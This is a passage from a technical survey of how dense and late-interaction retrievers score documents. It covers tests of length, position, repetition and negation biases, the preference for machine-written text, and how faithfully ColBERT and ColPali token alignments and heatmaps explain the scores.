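In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested these properties and two others using controlled edits that support causal claims. They started from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts as triples, such as (Assassin's Creed Unity, publisher, Ubisoft). Each triple consists of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. A template for each relation turns the triple into a question whose answer is the tail entity, such as "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?"

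Fayyaz and colleagues kept only questions for which a single sentence of the article, the evidence sentence, contains both entities. The annotations also show which other sentences mention either entity, so they could build two documents for each question that differ in one chosen property. They did this for 250 questions per property and scored the documents with six single-vector retrievers, two with mean pooling and four with CLS pooling.

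For each property, they applied a paired t-test to the differences between the two documents' scores. If $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\sigma_d$ the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ the number of questions, then

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sigma_d/\sqrt{n}} .$$

With 250 questions, a value above 1.97 or below −1.97 is significant at the 5% level. A value of 15.8 means that the average difference equals one standard deviation. The statistic therefore measures how consistently a retriever scores one version higher, and a tiny advantage that appears in every pair gives a very large $t$. It doesn't measure how many places a document would gain or lose in a real ranking.

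One test varied whether the document contained the answer. Both documents opened with a sentence naming the head entity and continued with the same neutral sentences. For "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", one opened with the statement that Leonessa is twinned with the French town of Gonesse, and the other with a description of where Leonessa lies. The two Dragon retrievers preferred the document with the answer most consistently. Contriever, which was trained only on unlabelled text, had a negative $t$, so on average it scored the document without the answer higher. In many cases the presence of the answer affected scores less consistently than the superficial properties in the other tests did.

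To test the effect of length, Fayyaz and colleagues compared the evidence sentence alone with the same sentence followed by the rest of the article, excluding further mentions of the head entity. For a question about the Simpsons episode "Lost Verizon", the longer document also described the plot. The retrievers consistently scored the single sentence higher. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to a "pollution effect", in which unrelated content weakens the evidence in the embedding. The toy example's arithmetic applies directly only to the two mean-pooling models, but the models with CLS pooling behaved the same way.

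BM25 also penalises long documents, so sensitivity to length is not unique to dense retrievers, nor is it always a fault. But we can discover a dense retriever's length penalty only by experiment, because the highlighted words do not show it.

The position test moved the evidence sentence further down an otherwise identical document. Every retriever then scored the document lower on average, and the effect was among the strongest for a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. This version averages its token vectors, which ignores their order, so position must already have affected the vectors themselves, a part of the process that the toy leaves out.

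In the repetition test, both documents contained the evidence sentence and two others, which mentioned the head entity again in only one of the documents. The retrievers preferred the document with more mentions, though less strongly than they preferred short documents or early evidence. This effect would at least be visible on a search page, because the page would bold the extra mentions.

The last test changed the shared words themselves. Re-DocRED lists several names for many entities, such as "NYC" and "New York City". When the question used the short name, all six retrievers scored the document with the short name higher than the one with the long name, with $t$ between 13.3 and 17.2. When the question used the long name, the document with the long name scored higher, with $t$ between 19.2 and 21.9. Length cannot explain both results, since the direction reversed with the question. Evidently,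 a document scores higher when it uses the same name for an entity as the question does. This partly supports explanations based on shared words, and it agrees with the drop in retrieval success that Zouak and colleagues found after rewording quotations.

### A document that repeats the name and omits the answer

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these properties to favor a document without the answer over one that contains it. For the question about the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity, they wrote a foil, a short document that gives the game's title twice and states that the game received mixed reviews, but doesn't name a publisher. The competing document includes a sentence stating that Ubisoft published the game, placed between two copies of a four-sentence passage about Isa, a town in Nigeria.

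| Retriever | Pairs in which the document with the answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.8% |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 0.8% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

With 250 pairs, 0.4% is one pair and 8.0% is 20. ColBERTv2 did little better than the single-vector models, although its MaxSim scoring relates differently to document length. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the foil, naming Electronic Arts as the publisher, five of the six retrievers they tested scored the foil above the other document in every pair.

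A highlighter would mark the title three times in the foil and once in the document with the answer. These marks reflect a real effect on the score, since repeated names raise it. But a user would probably take them as a sign that the foil addresses the question, when it is only about the right game. In the document with the answer, the highlighter would mark the one sentence that gives the publisher and none of the eight sentences about Isa, which probably did much to lower the document's score.

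The percentages describe an extreme case, since few real passages look like this one. It is also somewhat reasonable for a retriever that represents a document by its overall subject to rank a text about a Nigerian town low for a question about a video game. The pairs differ in length, position and repetition, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the result. Fayyaz and colleagues had earlier annotated 60 retrieval errors with the help of token heatmaps, and these annotations give some idea of what matters in practice. They noted a long document in 33 of the errors and a missing answer in 19, but position in only two, despite its clear effect in the controlled test.

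In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on five of the single-vector retrievers and ColBERTv2, using 200 pairs per property. Of the 24 combinations of retriever and property, 21 showed a significant preference. Length had the strongest effect, with an average absolute $t$ of 15.57, compared with 5.28 for position and 5.17 for repetition. Across the documents, scores correlated more with word overlap (0.43, ignoring the sign) than with length (0.36), repetition (0.21) or position (0.11), so shared words again matter but don't fully determine the score.

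Goyal and colleagues' main experiment shows that a lower $t$ does not necessarily mean less bias. After a language model rewrote the questions, the average absolute $t$ fell from 8.72 to 4.02, but the scores correlated more strongly with position and repetition, and the three retrievers tested on the foils still chose the right document in at most 3.6% of pairs. They conclude that rewriting mainly made the scores more variable, which lowers $t$ by increasing its denominator. The best result on the foils, 26.0% for COCO-DR, came from replacing the question with a passage generated by a language model that had first been trained on the source article, which contains the answer.

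The newest retriever in either study is ReasonIR-8B, from 2025, and Fayyaz and colleagues tested it only on the foils. No one seems to have published a repeat of the full set of paired tests on a 2026 embedding model.

### Position effects depend on training

In somewhat newer models, the effect of position doesn't always favour the beginning. *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark for position bias, reports that Qwen3-Embedding-8B favours information at the start of a document, while NV-Embed-v2 favours the end. One of its experiments used documents of at least 1,024 tokens with the relevant passage near the middle, and measured how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in each token's input vector. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was most sensitive at the very beginning. NV-Embed-v2 had low sensitivity over the first fifth of the document and became more sensitive from the midpoint to the end. Neither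 model's sensitivity peaked at the relevant passage. Sensitivity to tiny changes is only indirect evidence of what produced the score, but here it agrees with the models' retrieval results.

*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) moves the same evidence through ten positions in a document and compares retrievers that share a network but were trained differently. For one retriever based on ModernBERT-base, the cosine fell from 0.658 with the evidence in the first position to 0.637 in the tenth. For another, it rose from 0.562 in the first position to 0.583 in the ninth. For a third, it stayed between 0.614 and 0.616. Since the network was the same, training must account for much of the effect. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) reports that standard encoders under-represent the later segments of long documents. In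 models that use the vector of a start marker, it traces this to the network's pattern of attention, the mechanism by which one token takes in information from others.

These differences in cosine are small, at most about 0.02 in the ModernBERT-base example. Whether they change a ranking depends on how close the competing documents' scores are. In a large collection, many documents may score within 0.02 of one another.

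### When the meaning changes but the order stays the same

Negation is the reverse case, where a small edit changes what a passage states but often leaves the ranking unchanged. *NevIR* (2023), a benchmark for negation in retrieval, consists of pairs of nearly identical passages. For example, one might state that a box is locked and the other that it is unlocked. Each passage comes with a question that it fits better than the other passage does. A model passes a pair only if it ranks the right passage higher for both questions, so random ordering would pass 25% of the pairs.

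Many retrievers do much worse than random, and simple algebra explains why. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the embeddings of the passages and $q_1$ and $q_2$ those of the matching questions. With dot-product scores, a retriever passes if

$$q_1\cdot(d_1-d_2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad q_2\cdot(d_1-d_2)<0 .$$

The two questions are about the same subject, so $q_1$ and $q_2$ usually point in similar directions, and the two products tend to have the same sign. The same passage then ranks higher for both questions, and the pair counts as a failure. A retriever that ignored negation completely would therefore score close to 0%.

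*Reproducing NevIR* (Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the original results and added newer models. Its figures for the 1,380 test pairs range as follows.

| Type of model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Classical word matching (TF-IDF) | 2.0% | – |
| Learned word weights (SPLADE) | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Late interaction | 12.8% (ColBERTv2) | 19.8% (ColBERTv1) |
| Single-vector retrievers | 6.5% (DPR) | 39.0% (GritLM-7B) |
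| Rerankers that score one passage at a time | 24.9% (stsb-roberta-large) | 65.2% (jina-reranker-v2) |
| Language models that reorder a list | 11.4% (Qwen2-1.5B) | 77.3% (o3-mini) |

Of the 16 single-vector retrievers, 15 scored below the random baseline, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large at 22.6%. Several of the 15 have seven billion parameters, so even a large model can score below random. Most rerankers did better, probably because they can compare the negation in the passage directly with the question. Human readers get essentially all the pairs right.

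Single vectors can represent negation better than these figures suggest. Fine-tuning one small single-vector retriever on NevIR's training pairs raised its NevIR score from 11.1% to 50.1%. But its score on ordinary MS MARCO queries, the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, fell to 0.06. In one example, it no longer matched the name in the query and preferred passages about other well-known people. Stopping training at a better point kept the MS MARCO score at 0.20, with almost the same result on NevIR. The improvement didn't carry over to another benchmark, whose questions exclude something (for instance, by asking for flowers other than tulips), so the retriever may have learned patterns specific to NevIR.

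*NSFL* (2026) offers evidence that encoders register negation but give it too little weight. For a negated query $q_2$ with a positive counterpart $q_1$, it replaces the score of a document $d$ with

$$2S(q_2,d)-S(q_1,d)=S(q_2,d)+\big[S(q_2,d)-S(q_1,d)\big] .$$

The term in brackets is the change in score caused by the negation, so the formula counts that change twice. Counting it twice raised the share of pairs with both passages in the right order by 19% to 25%. The method needs the positive version of each question, which a search engine would not normally have. But the improvement shows that the original scores contained some information about negation.

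There seems to be no published NevIR score for a 2026 embedding model on its own. Bian, Xu and colleagues reported the closest result in October 2026, in *Preference Is Not Position*. They tested a search system that gives a weight of 0.70 to text-embedding-v4, a model from the Qwen3-Embedding series, and 0.15 each to BM25 and a learned word-weighting model. It ordered 10.79% of the pairs correctly. On average, the right passage ranked 3.96 and its twin 4.16, so the system found both easily but hardly distinguished between them. Reordering the first 20 results raised the share of correct pairs to 43.36% with the reranker bge-reranker-v2-m3 and to 58.99% with the language model Qwen3-14B. Bian and colleagues give no separate result for the embedding model, and they warn against comparing these figures with other NevIR scores, partly because the system searches a whole collection and combines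 three methods.

Highlighted words mislead here for a different reason than in the length and position tests. If a user asks about a locked box and gets the passage about an unlocked one, a highlighter marks "box" and other words on the subject. Those words may well have produced most of the score, so the explanation could be fairly faithful, but the passage states the opposite of what the user was looking for.

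### Text written by language models

Whether retrievers also prefer text written by a language model is more disputed. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) summarises the claim, known as source bias, that neural retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, while word-based methods vary in their preference. Researchers test this by having a language model rewrite each passage in a collection, then having retrievers rank both versions together. The rewritten passage has roughly the same meaning but different wording, so it may share more or fewer words with the query than the original does. This test is therefore worse than moving a sentence at isolating what affects the score besides shared words.

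Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the preference for machine text in retrievers trained on MS MARCO but dispute that it is inherent to dense retrievers. They measured ranking quality at the top position separately for human and machine text, then expressed the difference as a percentage of the average of the two. Their printed formula divides by the sum, but the published numbers match the average. Positive values indicate a preference for human text. On SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, Contriever scored +19.9 before supervised training and −25.5 after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, it went from +17.7 to −22.6.

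They describe the shift towards machine text as consistent, but their figures are more mixed. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, seven of eight combinations of model and dataset favoured machine text at rank one, but only five had moved in that direction. The other three had started with an extreme preference for machine text and lost most of it. A stronger experiment fine-tuned Contriever on Natural Questions twice, once with the original passages and once with machine-written versions of them. The first model scored +96.4 and the second −49.7. Only the authorship of the passages differed between the two runs, so the training text can determine the preference.

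Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, reach a similar conclusion from 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels put more machine than human text in their top five results on every dataset, although some differences were not significant. Results for general-purpose embedding models were mixed. Three retrievers trained without labels favoured machine text in 16 of 42 combinations of model and dataset before fine-tuning on MS MARCO, and in 38 afterwards. The machine-written passages were often shorter, which the results on length suggest would give them an advantage, so Huang and colleagues had them lengthened without changing the meaning. The preference varied in strength with length but kept its direction.

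Huang and colleagues attribute the preference for machine-written passages to the contrastive loss, which rewards any feature that separates positives from negatives. Passages that annotators marked as relevant in MS MARCO are on average more predictable to a language model, and contain slightly rarer words, than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. If they are right about the cause, the preference should weaken when positives and negatives come from the same pool. Using only other questions' positives as negatives did reduce it, from −0.097 to −0.023 on a scale from −1 (only machine text in the top five) to 1 (only human text). It also made retrieval worse, and they acknowledge that changing the negatives also affects how difficult they are.

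Predictability explains very little of the retrievers' scores, so they must be responding mostly to something else in machine text. Its correlation with the scores of the five label-trained retrievers was between −0.033 and −0.021, which is at most about a tenth of a percent of the variation. Xion and Nejdl attached a word-prediction layer to fine-tuned retrievers and checked whether the passage that was more predictable to the retriever also received the higher score. It did about as often as expected by chance, and in only 46.1% of pairs for the fine-tuned Contriever on SciFact.

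The most direct evidence comes from changing the embeddings and leaving the text alone. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between the embeddings of machine and human versions of the same passages, scaled the result to a unit vector $n$, and removed this direction from each passage embedding $v$:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot n)\,n .$$

The researchers estimated the direction $n$ from datasets other than the one they tested. Averaged over five datasets, the preference for machine text fell to between 10% and 67% of its original size, depending on the retriever. The query and the passages contained the same words before and after, so any highlights of shared words would have been identical. The direction may combine several properties, including length, and the experiment doesn't identify them.

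Neither study includes a retriever from 2025 or 2026, and there seems to be no comparable test of a 2026 embedding model. Results for general-purpose models are mixed, so it is hard to predict how such a test would turn out.

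## Token alignments in late-interaction models

Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, introduced the best-known late-interaction model, which scores a document by matching its tokens with the query's. If the query's tokens have vectors $q_1,\dots,q_m$ and the document's have $d_1,\dots,d_n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MaxSim}(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{1\le j\le n} q_i\cdot d_j .$$

For each query token, a late-interaction model finds the most similar document token, then adds up these highest similarities. ColBERT represents each token as a 128-dimensional unit vector, so each similarity is a cosine.

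People usually display the matches as a heatmap, a grid with a column for each query token and a row for each document token. The colour of each cell shows how similar its two tokens are, and the score is the sum of the highest similarity in each column. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Dense Multi-Representation Retrieval Models* (Wang, Macdonald and colleagues, 2023) includes such a grid for the query "why did the us voluntarily enter ww1" and the document "the usa entered ww2 because of pearl harbor". ColBERT matches "the" and the two pieces of "ww" with the same tokens in the document, "why" with "because", and "enter" with "entered". Most of these matches look sensible, although the query is about the First World War and the document is about the Second.

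### What the alignment gets exactly right

The marked cells are the terms of the sum, so if the grid includes every column, they add up exactly to the score, as the word weights do in BM25. The two formulas are related, because MaxSim would reduce to keyword matching if similarity were 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others, as *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) points out. For a single-vector retriever, by contrast, researchers usually have to estimate each token's contribution.

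Alignments also show why one document ranks above another. Suppose a query has two tokens, and their best similarities are 0.9 and 0.7 in document A and 0.6 and 0.8 in document B. A outscores B 1.6 to 1.4. The first query token adds 0.3 to A's lead, and the second subtracts 0.1.

The grid is less useful for judging how much the score depends on a particular document token. If the query token "guy" has a similarity of 0.80 with "villain" and 0.78 with "Sauron", the grid marks only "villain". But deleting the vector for "villain" would lower the score by 0.02, because "Sauron" would become the best match.

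Deleting the word "villain" from the text is a different test, because the encoder then computes new vectors for the remaining tokens. *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) looks for ways to store fewer vectors per document. In a pilot experiment, discarding token vectors after encoding harmed retrieval less than removing the tokens from the input. This suggests that even if a word's own vector is never the best match, the word can help by influencing the vectors of its neighbours, an effect that no cell in the grid shows.

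### Token names and contextual vectors

A bigger problem is that each number in the grid is the similarity between two contextual vectors, but the rows and columns are labelled with the input tokens. In a toy example, the query contains "of" with the vector (0.9, 0.436) and "shingles" with (1, 0). The document contains "shingles" with (1, 0) and "of" with (0, 1). The query's "of" aligns with the document's "shingles" because their similarity is 0.9, while its similarity with the document's "of" is only 0.436. The query's "shingles" also aligns with the document's "shingles", with a similarity of 1. The total score is 1.9, and the query's "of" contributes 0.9, or 47%.

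Both terms in the score come from the document's vector for "shingles", although a reader going by the token names would conclude that nearly half the score comes from a preposition. Deleting the "shingles" vector would reduce the score from 1.9 to 0.436, while deleting the document's vector for "of" would not change it.

Something similar happens in the real model. In *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, Formal and colleagues used a slightly simplified ColBERT to rerank up to 1,000 BM25 results for each of 400 queries. In the query "the symptoms of shingles", "of" mostly matched "shingles". They measured a word's importance by leaving its terms out of the sum and comparing the new ranking with the original, with 1 meaning an identical order. Leaving out "of" gave 0.93 and leaving out "shingles" gave 0.88, so the subject seems hardly more important than the preposition. One likely reason is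 that "of" still represented the subject after they removed "shingles". Another is that most of the BM25 results probably mentioned shingles.

The word "come" in "when did family feud come out ?", a question about a television show, is a more extreme case. In 97% of the documents, it matched a token that was not in the query. These tokens included "released" and "july", which make some sense, but also "landing" and "rodgers".

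Formal and colleagues compared each query word's similarity when it matched the same word in a document with its similarity when it matched a different one. The advantage of an exact match grew with the word's rarity (r = 0.667). In "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", the advantage was 0.11 for "of" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy". When a word was split into several tokens, they added up the tokens' values. Rare words are split more often, so part of this trend may come from the splitting.

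They then collected the vectors that each token received in different texts and measured how closely these vectors pointed in the same direction. The vectors of rarer tokens were more consistent in direction (r = 0.77), while those of common tokens varied with context. A rare word like "hypertrophy" is therefore a fairly reliable label for what its vector represents, but a common word like "of" is a poor one. The weights of rare words are not necessarily more trustworthy, since the same researchers later found that ColBERT makes too little use of words that were rare in its training queries.

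Wang and colleagues measured how much of the score comes from matches between different tokens. In ColBERT's top ten results on a standard set of test queries, these matches supplied 39% of the score, excluding special tokens, which stand for no word. Nearly all of that 39% involved very common document tokens. Such matches with the rarest quarter of document tokens supplied about 0.1% of the score.

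Liu and colleagues found that 69.1% of ColBERT's score for relevant passages comes from document tokens that also occur in the query. This figure includes tokens matched to a different query word, so it can be higher than the share from exact matches. In the toy example, it would be 100%, because "shingles" is in the query, even though one of the two matches joins "of" to "shingles". Liu and colleagues also found that stop words, very common words such as "the", supplied 25.7% of the score.

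A type of match can make up a large share of the score without having a large effect on the ranking. Wang and colleagues reordered BM25's results using only one type of match at a time, and measured the ranking quality of the first ten results with nDCG@10, on a scale from 0 to 1. BM25's original order scored 0.494. ColRoBERTa is a version of ColBERT built on another language model, RoBERTa.

| Matches used for scoring | ColBERT | ColRoBERTa |
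|---|---|---|
| All | 0.707 | 0.695 |
| Identical tokens only | 0.527 | 0.397 |
| Different tokens only | 0.139 | 0.261 |
| Special tokens only | 0.519 | 0.635 |

Matches between different tokens supply 39% of ColBERT's word-based score but produce a very poor ranking by themselves. Perhaps common query words have a similar match in almost every document, so they add about the same amount to each score. Matches between different tokens still seem to help in combination with identical ones, since identical tokens alone perform much worse than the full model.

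The vectors of common tokens evidently matter more in ColBERTv2 than in ColBERT, so the 2020 findings on rare words may not apply to ColBERTv2 unchanged. Liu and colleagues discarded the vectors of the most common quarter of tokens in each document. Mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, fell only from 0.363 to 0.360 for ColBERT, but from 0.397 to 0.360 for ColBERTv2, a successor with a better training method.

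### Query tokens that stand for no word

Heatmaps often leave out special tokens, which is a problem given the good results for these tokens. Special tokens include the markers at the start and end of the text, but most of those in a ColBERT query are MASK tokens. BERT's original training used MASK tokens to replace hidden words, whereas ColBERT uses them to pad short queries to 32 tokens. A query of seven word tokens and three markers receives 22 MASK tokens, so 25 of the 32 terms in the score correspond to no word. Wang and colleagues omit them from their printed grid, and Formal and colleagues removed them from their model to simplify the analysis.

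Most late-interaction models still cut queries or pad them with MASK tokens to a fixed length, according to *LEMUR* (2026). The Turkish retriever in *MoganColBERT-TR* (August 2026) pads them to ColBERT's original length of 32 tokens.

Khattab and Zaharia intended the MASK tokens to add new terms to the query or to change the weight of existing ones. Descriptions of ColBERT often emphasise the new terms. *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) suggests that for a query containing "American Independence Day", the model might add a term like "Fourth of July".

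Most of the evidence suggests that MASK tokens reweight existing query terms. Giacalone and Zanibbi (2024), in *ColBERT [MASK] Tokens Perform Term Weighting and Exhibit Cyclic Contextualization*, replaced every MASK vector in ColBERTv2 with the most similar vector from the rest of the query. This would remove any new term but keep the extra weight on existing ones. Across 99 queries, nDCG@10 fell from 0.749 to 0.745, which was not significant. Over the first 1,000 results, nDCG fell significantly, from 0.712 to 0.703, so the MASK vectors seem to contain a little information that the copies lack.

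The weighting affects the ranking. In ColBERTv2, MASK tokens do not change the vectors of the other query tokens, so removing them isolates their effect on the ranking. Giacalone and Zanibbi varied the number of MASK tokens from 0 to 96 and found that ranking quality was significantly worse with eight or fewer. Quality was lower with a few MASK tokens than with none, perhaps because a few emphasised only some of the important words. It rose sharply up to about 24 MASK tokens, where the average query reached 32 tokens, and then levelled off. In a separate comparison, extending the queries to 128 tokens changed nDCG@10 only from 0.749 to 0.743, although the great majority of the terms then corresponded to no word.

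Late interaction does not require MASK tokens, although they are important to the scores of a model trained with them. Formal and colleagues trained a simplified ColBERT without MASK tokens, and it did almost as well on MS MARCO as the original (0.343 compared with 0.349).

A heatmap that hides the MASK columns may mislead readers about which words matter. Suppose "symptoms" contributes 0.8 to the score and "shingles" 0.9. Of four MASK tokens, one behaves like "symptoms" and adds another 0.8, while the other three behave like "shingles" and add 0.9 each. In the visible columns, "shingles" accounts for 53% of the score. If each MASK token is counted toward the word it behaves like, that share rises to 3.6 out of 5.2, or 69%.

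We could correct the display by crediting each MASK token to the nearest query word, but the decomposition would then be approximate rather than exact. The weighting can also change when the query's meaning doesn't. When Giacalone and Zanibbi reordered queries, for example from "what is love" to "love is what", the MASK vectors shifted far more than the word vectors. *Introducing Neural Bag of Whole-Words with ColBERTer* (2022) acknowledges that it is hard to explain reliably to users what each MASK token stands for.

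Newer systems can add other terms to the score that belong to no token. The retriever in *UIBK-Embedding* (October 2026) splits a vector for the whole text into three parts and stores them alongside the token vectors. Its MaxSim score therefore includes a comparison of whole texts, as in a single-vector retriever. A word alignment would not explain that part of the score.

### Long documents have more chances to match

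A document's length can also affect its MaxSim score. Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, explain why this effect is strongest in causal encoders, where each token takes in information only from the tokens before it. If we add text to the end of a document, the vectors of the earlier tokens stay the same. The old set of vectors $D$ is then part of the new set $D'$, so for every query token $q_i$

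$$\max_{d\in D'} q_i\cdot d\;\ge\;\max_{d\in D} q_i\cdot d .$$

If adding text to a document leaves its existing token vectors unchanged, each query token's best match stays the same or improves, so the total score cannot fall, whatever the added text is about. With bidirectional encoders such as ColBERT's, the total can fall, because new text can change the vectors of all the other tokens. ColBERTv2, for instance, usually scored the shorter foil above the longer document that contained the answer.

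Edy and colleagues tested four models on 649 queries and a merged collection of 56,718 passages. They estimated how much passages of a given length lowered ranking quality, compared with what they would expect if length had no effect.

| Model | Type | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| jina-embeddings-v4 | causal, late interaction | harm increases almost steadily with length |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | causal, single-vector | no significant effect |
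| GTE-ModernColBERT-v1 | bidirectional, late interaction | very long passages do more harm, very short ones less |
| ColBERT-Zero | bidirectional, late interaction | very long passages do more harm, very short ones less |

The wrong passages that jina-embeddings-v4 retrieved were also much longer than the relevant ones, while Qwen3-Embedding-4B showed little of this difference. The algebra proves that added text cannot lower the score in a causal late-interaction model, but the experiment is weaker evidence of how much this matters in practice, because long passages cover more subjects and the models differ in training and size as well as in type. Edy and colleagues call for a controlled test that varies length and relevance separately.

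A heatmap for one document gives little indication that longer passages are more likely to contain a strong match by chance. Suppose each unrelated token has a 1% chance of reaching a similarity of 0.6 with a given query token. If the chances are independent, a passage of 50 such tokens has a 39% chance of containing at least one match that strong, and a passage of 500 has a 99% chance. The heatmap would highlight the match in either passage, and the match would look like evidence about the passage's content.

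With a causal encoder, we can recover part of the effect by deleting the last rows of the grid, which gives the score of the shortened text. If the score drops, the later text had raised it. To tell whether that text was relevant or merely provided more chances to match, we would have to compare many documents of different lengths.

MaxSim also counts only the best match for each query token, so a document with ten good matches for a token gains nothing over a document with one. Edy and colleagues tested whether this discards useful information. They took queries whose right document had missed the top ten and compared that document's full range of token similarities with those of wrong documents. For ColBERT-Zero, the right documents had higher similarities below the best matches in one dataset, but not on average across 201 failed queries. For jina-embeddings-v4, the pattern appeared in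 none of the datasets. Marking only the best matches therefore doesn't seem to hide a general sign of relevance, though the second-best match still shows how easily another token could replace the best one.

### Alignments borrowed from another model

A ColBERT alignment shows how each query token contributes to ColBERT's own score. A developer might display these alignments beside documents ranked by a single-vector retriever, such as DPR, because they are easy to read. But DPR compares two CLS vectors and never calculates ColBERT's token similarities. The alignment may suggest a good reason to read a passage, but it doesn't explain DPR's score.

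Two late-interaction models can align the same texts differently. For the query about the First World War, ColRoBERTa's token matches differ from ColBERT's. On the same test queries, the two models rank BM25's results about equally well (0.695 and 0.707), but matches between different tokens make up 61% of ColRoBERTa's word-based score and 39% of ColBERT's.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to capital letters. RoBERTa has a single token for "casualties" but splits "Casualties" into three, so it can't match the two as identical tokens. ColBERT can, because its version of BERT ignores capitals. If two models get such similar results through different matches, similar rankings from DPR and ColBERT would not show that ColBERT's alignment explains DPR.

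When alignments are borrowed from ColBERT to explain another retriever's ranking, it is also hard to recognise when they are wrong, because MaxSim finds a best match for every query token in any document, even the one ranked last. We could test a borrowed alignment by replacing a word that ColBERT aligned and checking whether the other retriever's score for the document changes.

Storing a vector for every token takes a lot of space, so *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* recommends using ColBERT to reorder the first results from a faster method such as BM25. ColBERT's alignments then explain the final order of those results, but not why the faster method retrieved them.

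### Similarity maps for page images

Some newer models apply late interaction to images of document pages. ColPali divides a page into a 32-by-32 grid of patches, gives each patch a vector, and matches each query token with its most similar patch. We can lay the similarities over the page as a map, which seems to show where the model found the answer.

Image patches, like text tokens, have contextual vectors, so the brightest patch in a heatmap may not be where the information is. Qiao, Ju and colleagues (2025) found in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction* that ColPali's query tokens tend to match patches containing similar-looking text, or patches next to those. ColPali also pads its queries with special tokens, as ColBERT does.

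Even when a map correctly shows which patch matched, we may have to guess why. In an example from *POQD* (2025), the model ranks a photograph of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, above the right image for the query "Hong Kong". The token "kong" matches a mostly black patch in his photograph. The token is also similar to a picture of a black, gorilla-like monster, so the model may have associated "kong" with King Kong and then with black areas, though the map doesn't show this.

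*NeoMME* (September 2026) gives a more encouraging example. For a question about which hour of the day had the highest electricity generation, the map for "hour" is bright around the chart's title, the axis label and the numbered hours. *NeoMME* still describes such maps as a qualitative diagnostic, not a complete explanation of the score. The score can include matches with positions that don't correspond to any part of the page, and some background patches may be bright because the image encoder produces unusually long vectors for them, not because of anything visible there.

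In *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation*, Georgiou (2025) tested whether similarity maps can locate the evidence on a page. Georgiou used maps from ColQwen3-4B, a model of the same family, to choose regions of text, then compared these with boxes marking the right evidence. In 59.7% of cases, the region and the box overlapped by at least half of their combined area, compared with about 6.7% for randomly chosen regions. The test assumed that the system had already found the right page.

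This is good evidence that the maps help people find the relevant part of a page, but it doesn't show what produced the page's score. Georgiou's maps colour each patch by its highest similarity to any query token, whereas MaxSim takes each query token's highest similarity to any patch. If one patch has a similarity of 0.81 with a token and another has 0.80, both look bright, but the second adds nothing to the score unless it is the best match for another token. We could test whether a bright region affects the score by blanking it out and rescoring the page, although this might also change the vectors of the surrounding patches.

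## Token attributions for single-vector retrievers

A late-interaction retriever such as ColBERT scores a document by summing token matches, so we can read the alignment directly from the calculation. A single-vector retriever such as DPR takes the dot product of one query vector and one document vector, without comparing query tokens with document tokens. To draw a heatmap for it, researchers need a separate method that traces both vectors back to the input tokens and assigns part of the score to each token pair. The result looks like ColBERT's grid, but it depends on the choice of method, because the retriever's formula doesn't determine how to divide the score among the pairs.

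### Why the shares belong to pairs of tokens

If the word "rings" adds the vector (1, 0) to a query's embedding, it raises the score of a document with the embedding (0.8, 0.1) by 0.8 and lowers the score of a document with the embedding (−0.2, 0.9) by 0.2. A query word's contribution to the score therefore depends on the document.

Calculating each query word's share of the score with the document held fixed, then doing the same for the document's words, doesn't show which pairs of words contribute to the score. Suppose "lord" and "rings" occur in both the query and a passage, and the score is 2. In one retriever, the two pairs of identical words might contribute 1 each. In another, all four possible pairs might contribute 0.5 each. Every word's total is 1 in both cases. Opitz and colleagues therefore consider methods that score single tokens insufficient for similarity models, and call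 for second-order methods, which score pairs.

### Integrated Jacobians, step by step

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) derives a second-order method for models that encode two texts with the same network. The method extends integrated gradients, which is designed for models with one input.

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't generally give the output. For $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=3$, the gradient is 6 and the product is 18, but the output is 9. Integrated gradients instead average the gradient along the straight line from a neutral reference input, here 0, to the actual input. The average gradient between 0 and 3 is 3, and multiplying it by the input gives 9, which matches the output.

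With two texts $a$ and $b$, an encoder $e$ and the score $f(a,b)=e(a)\cdot e(b)$, there are two reference inputs, $r_a$ and $r_b$. The method explains the quantity

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij} .$$

This is the part of the score that the two texts produce together, beyond what each produces with a neutral partner. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the left-hand side equals

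$$\big[e(a)-e(r_a)\big]\cdot\big[e(b)-e(r_b)\big] .$$

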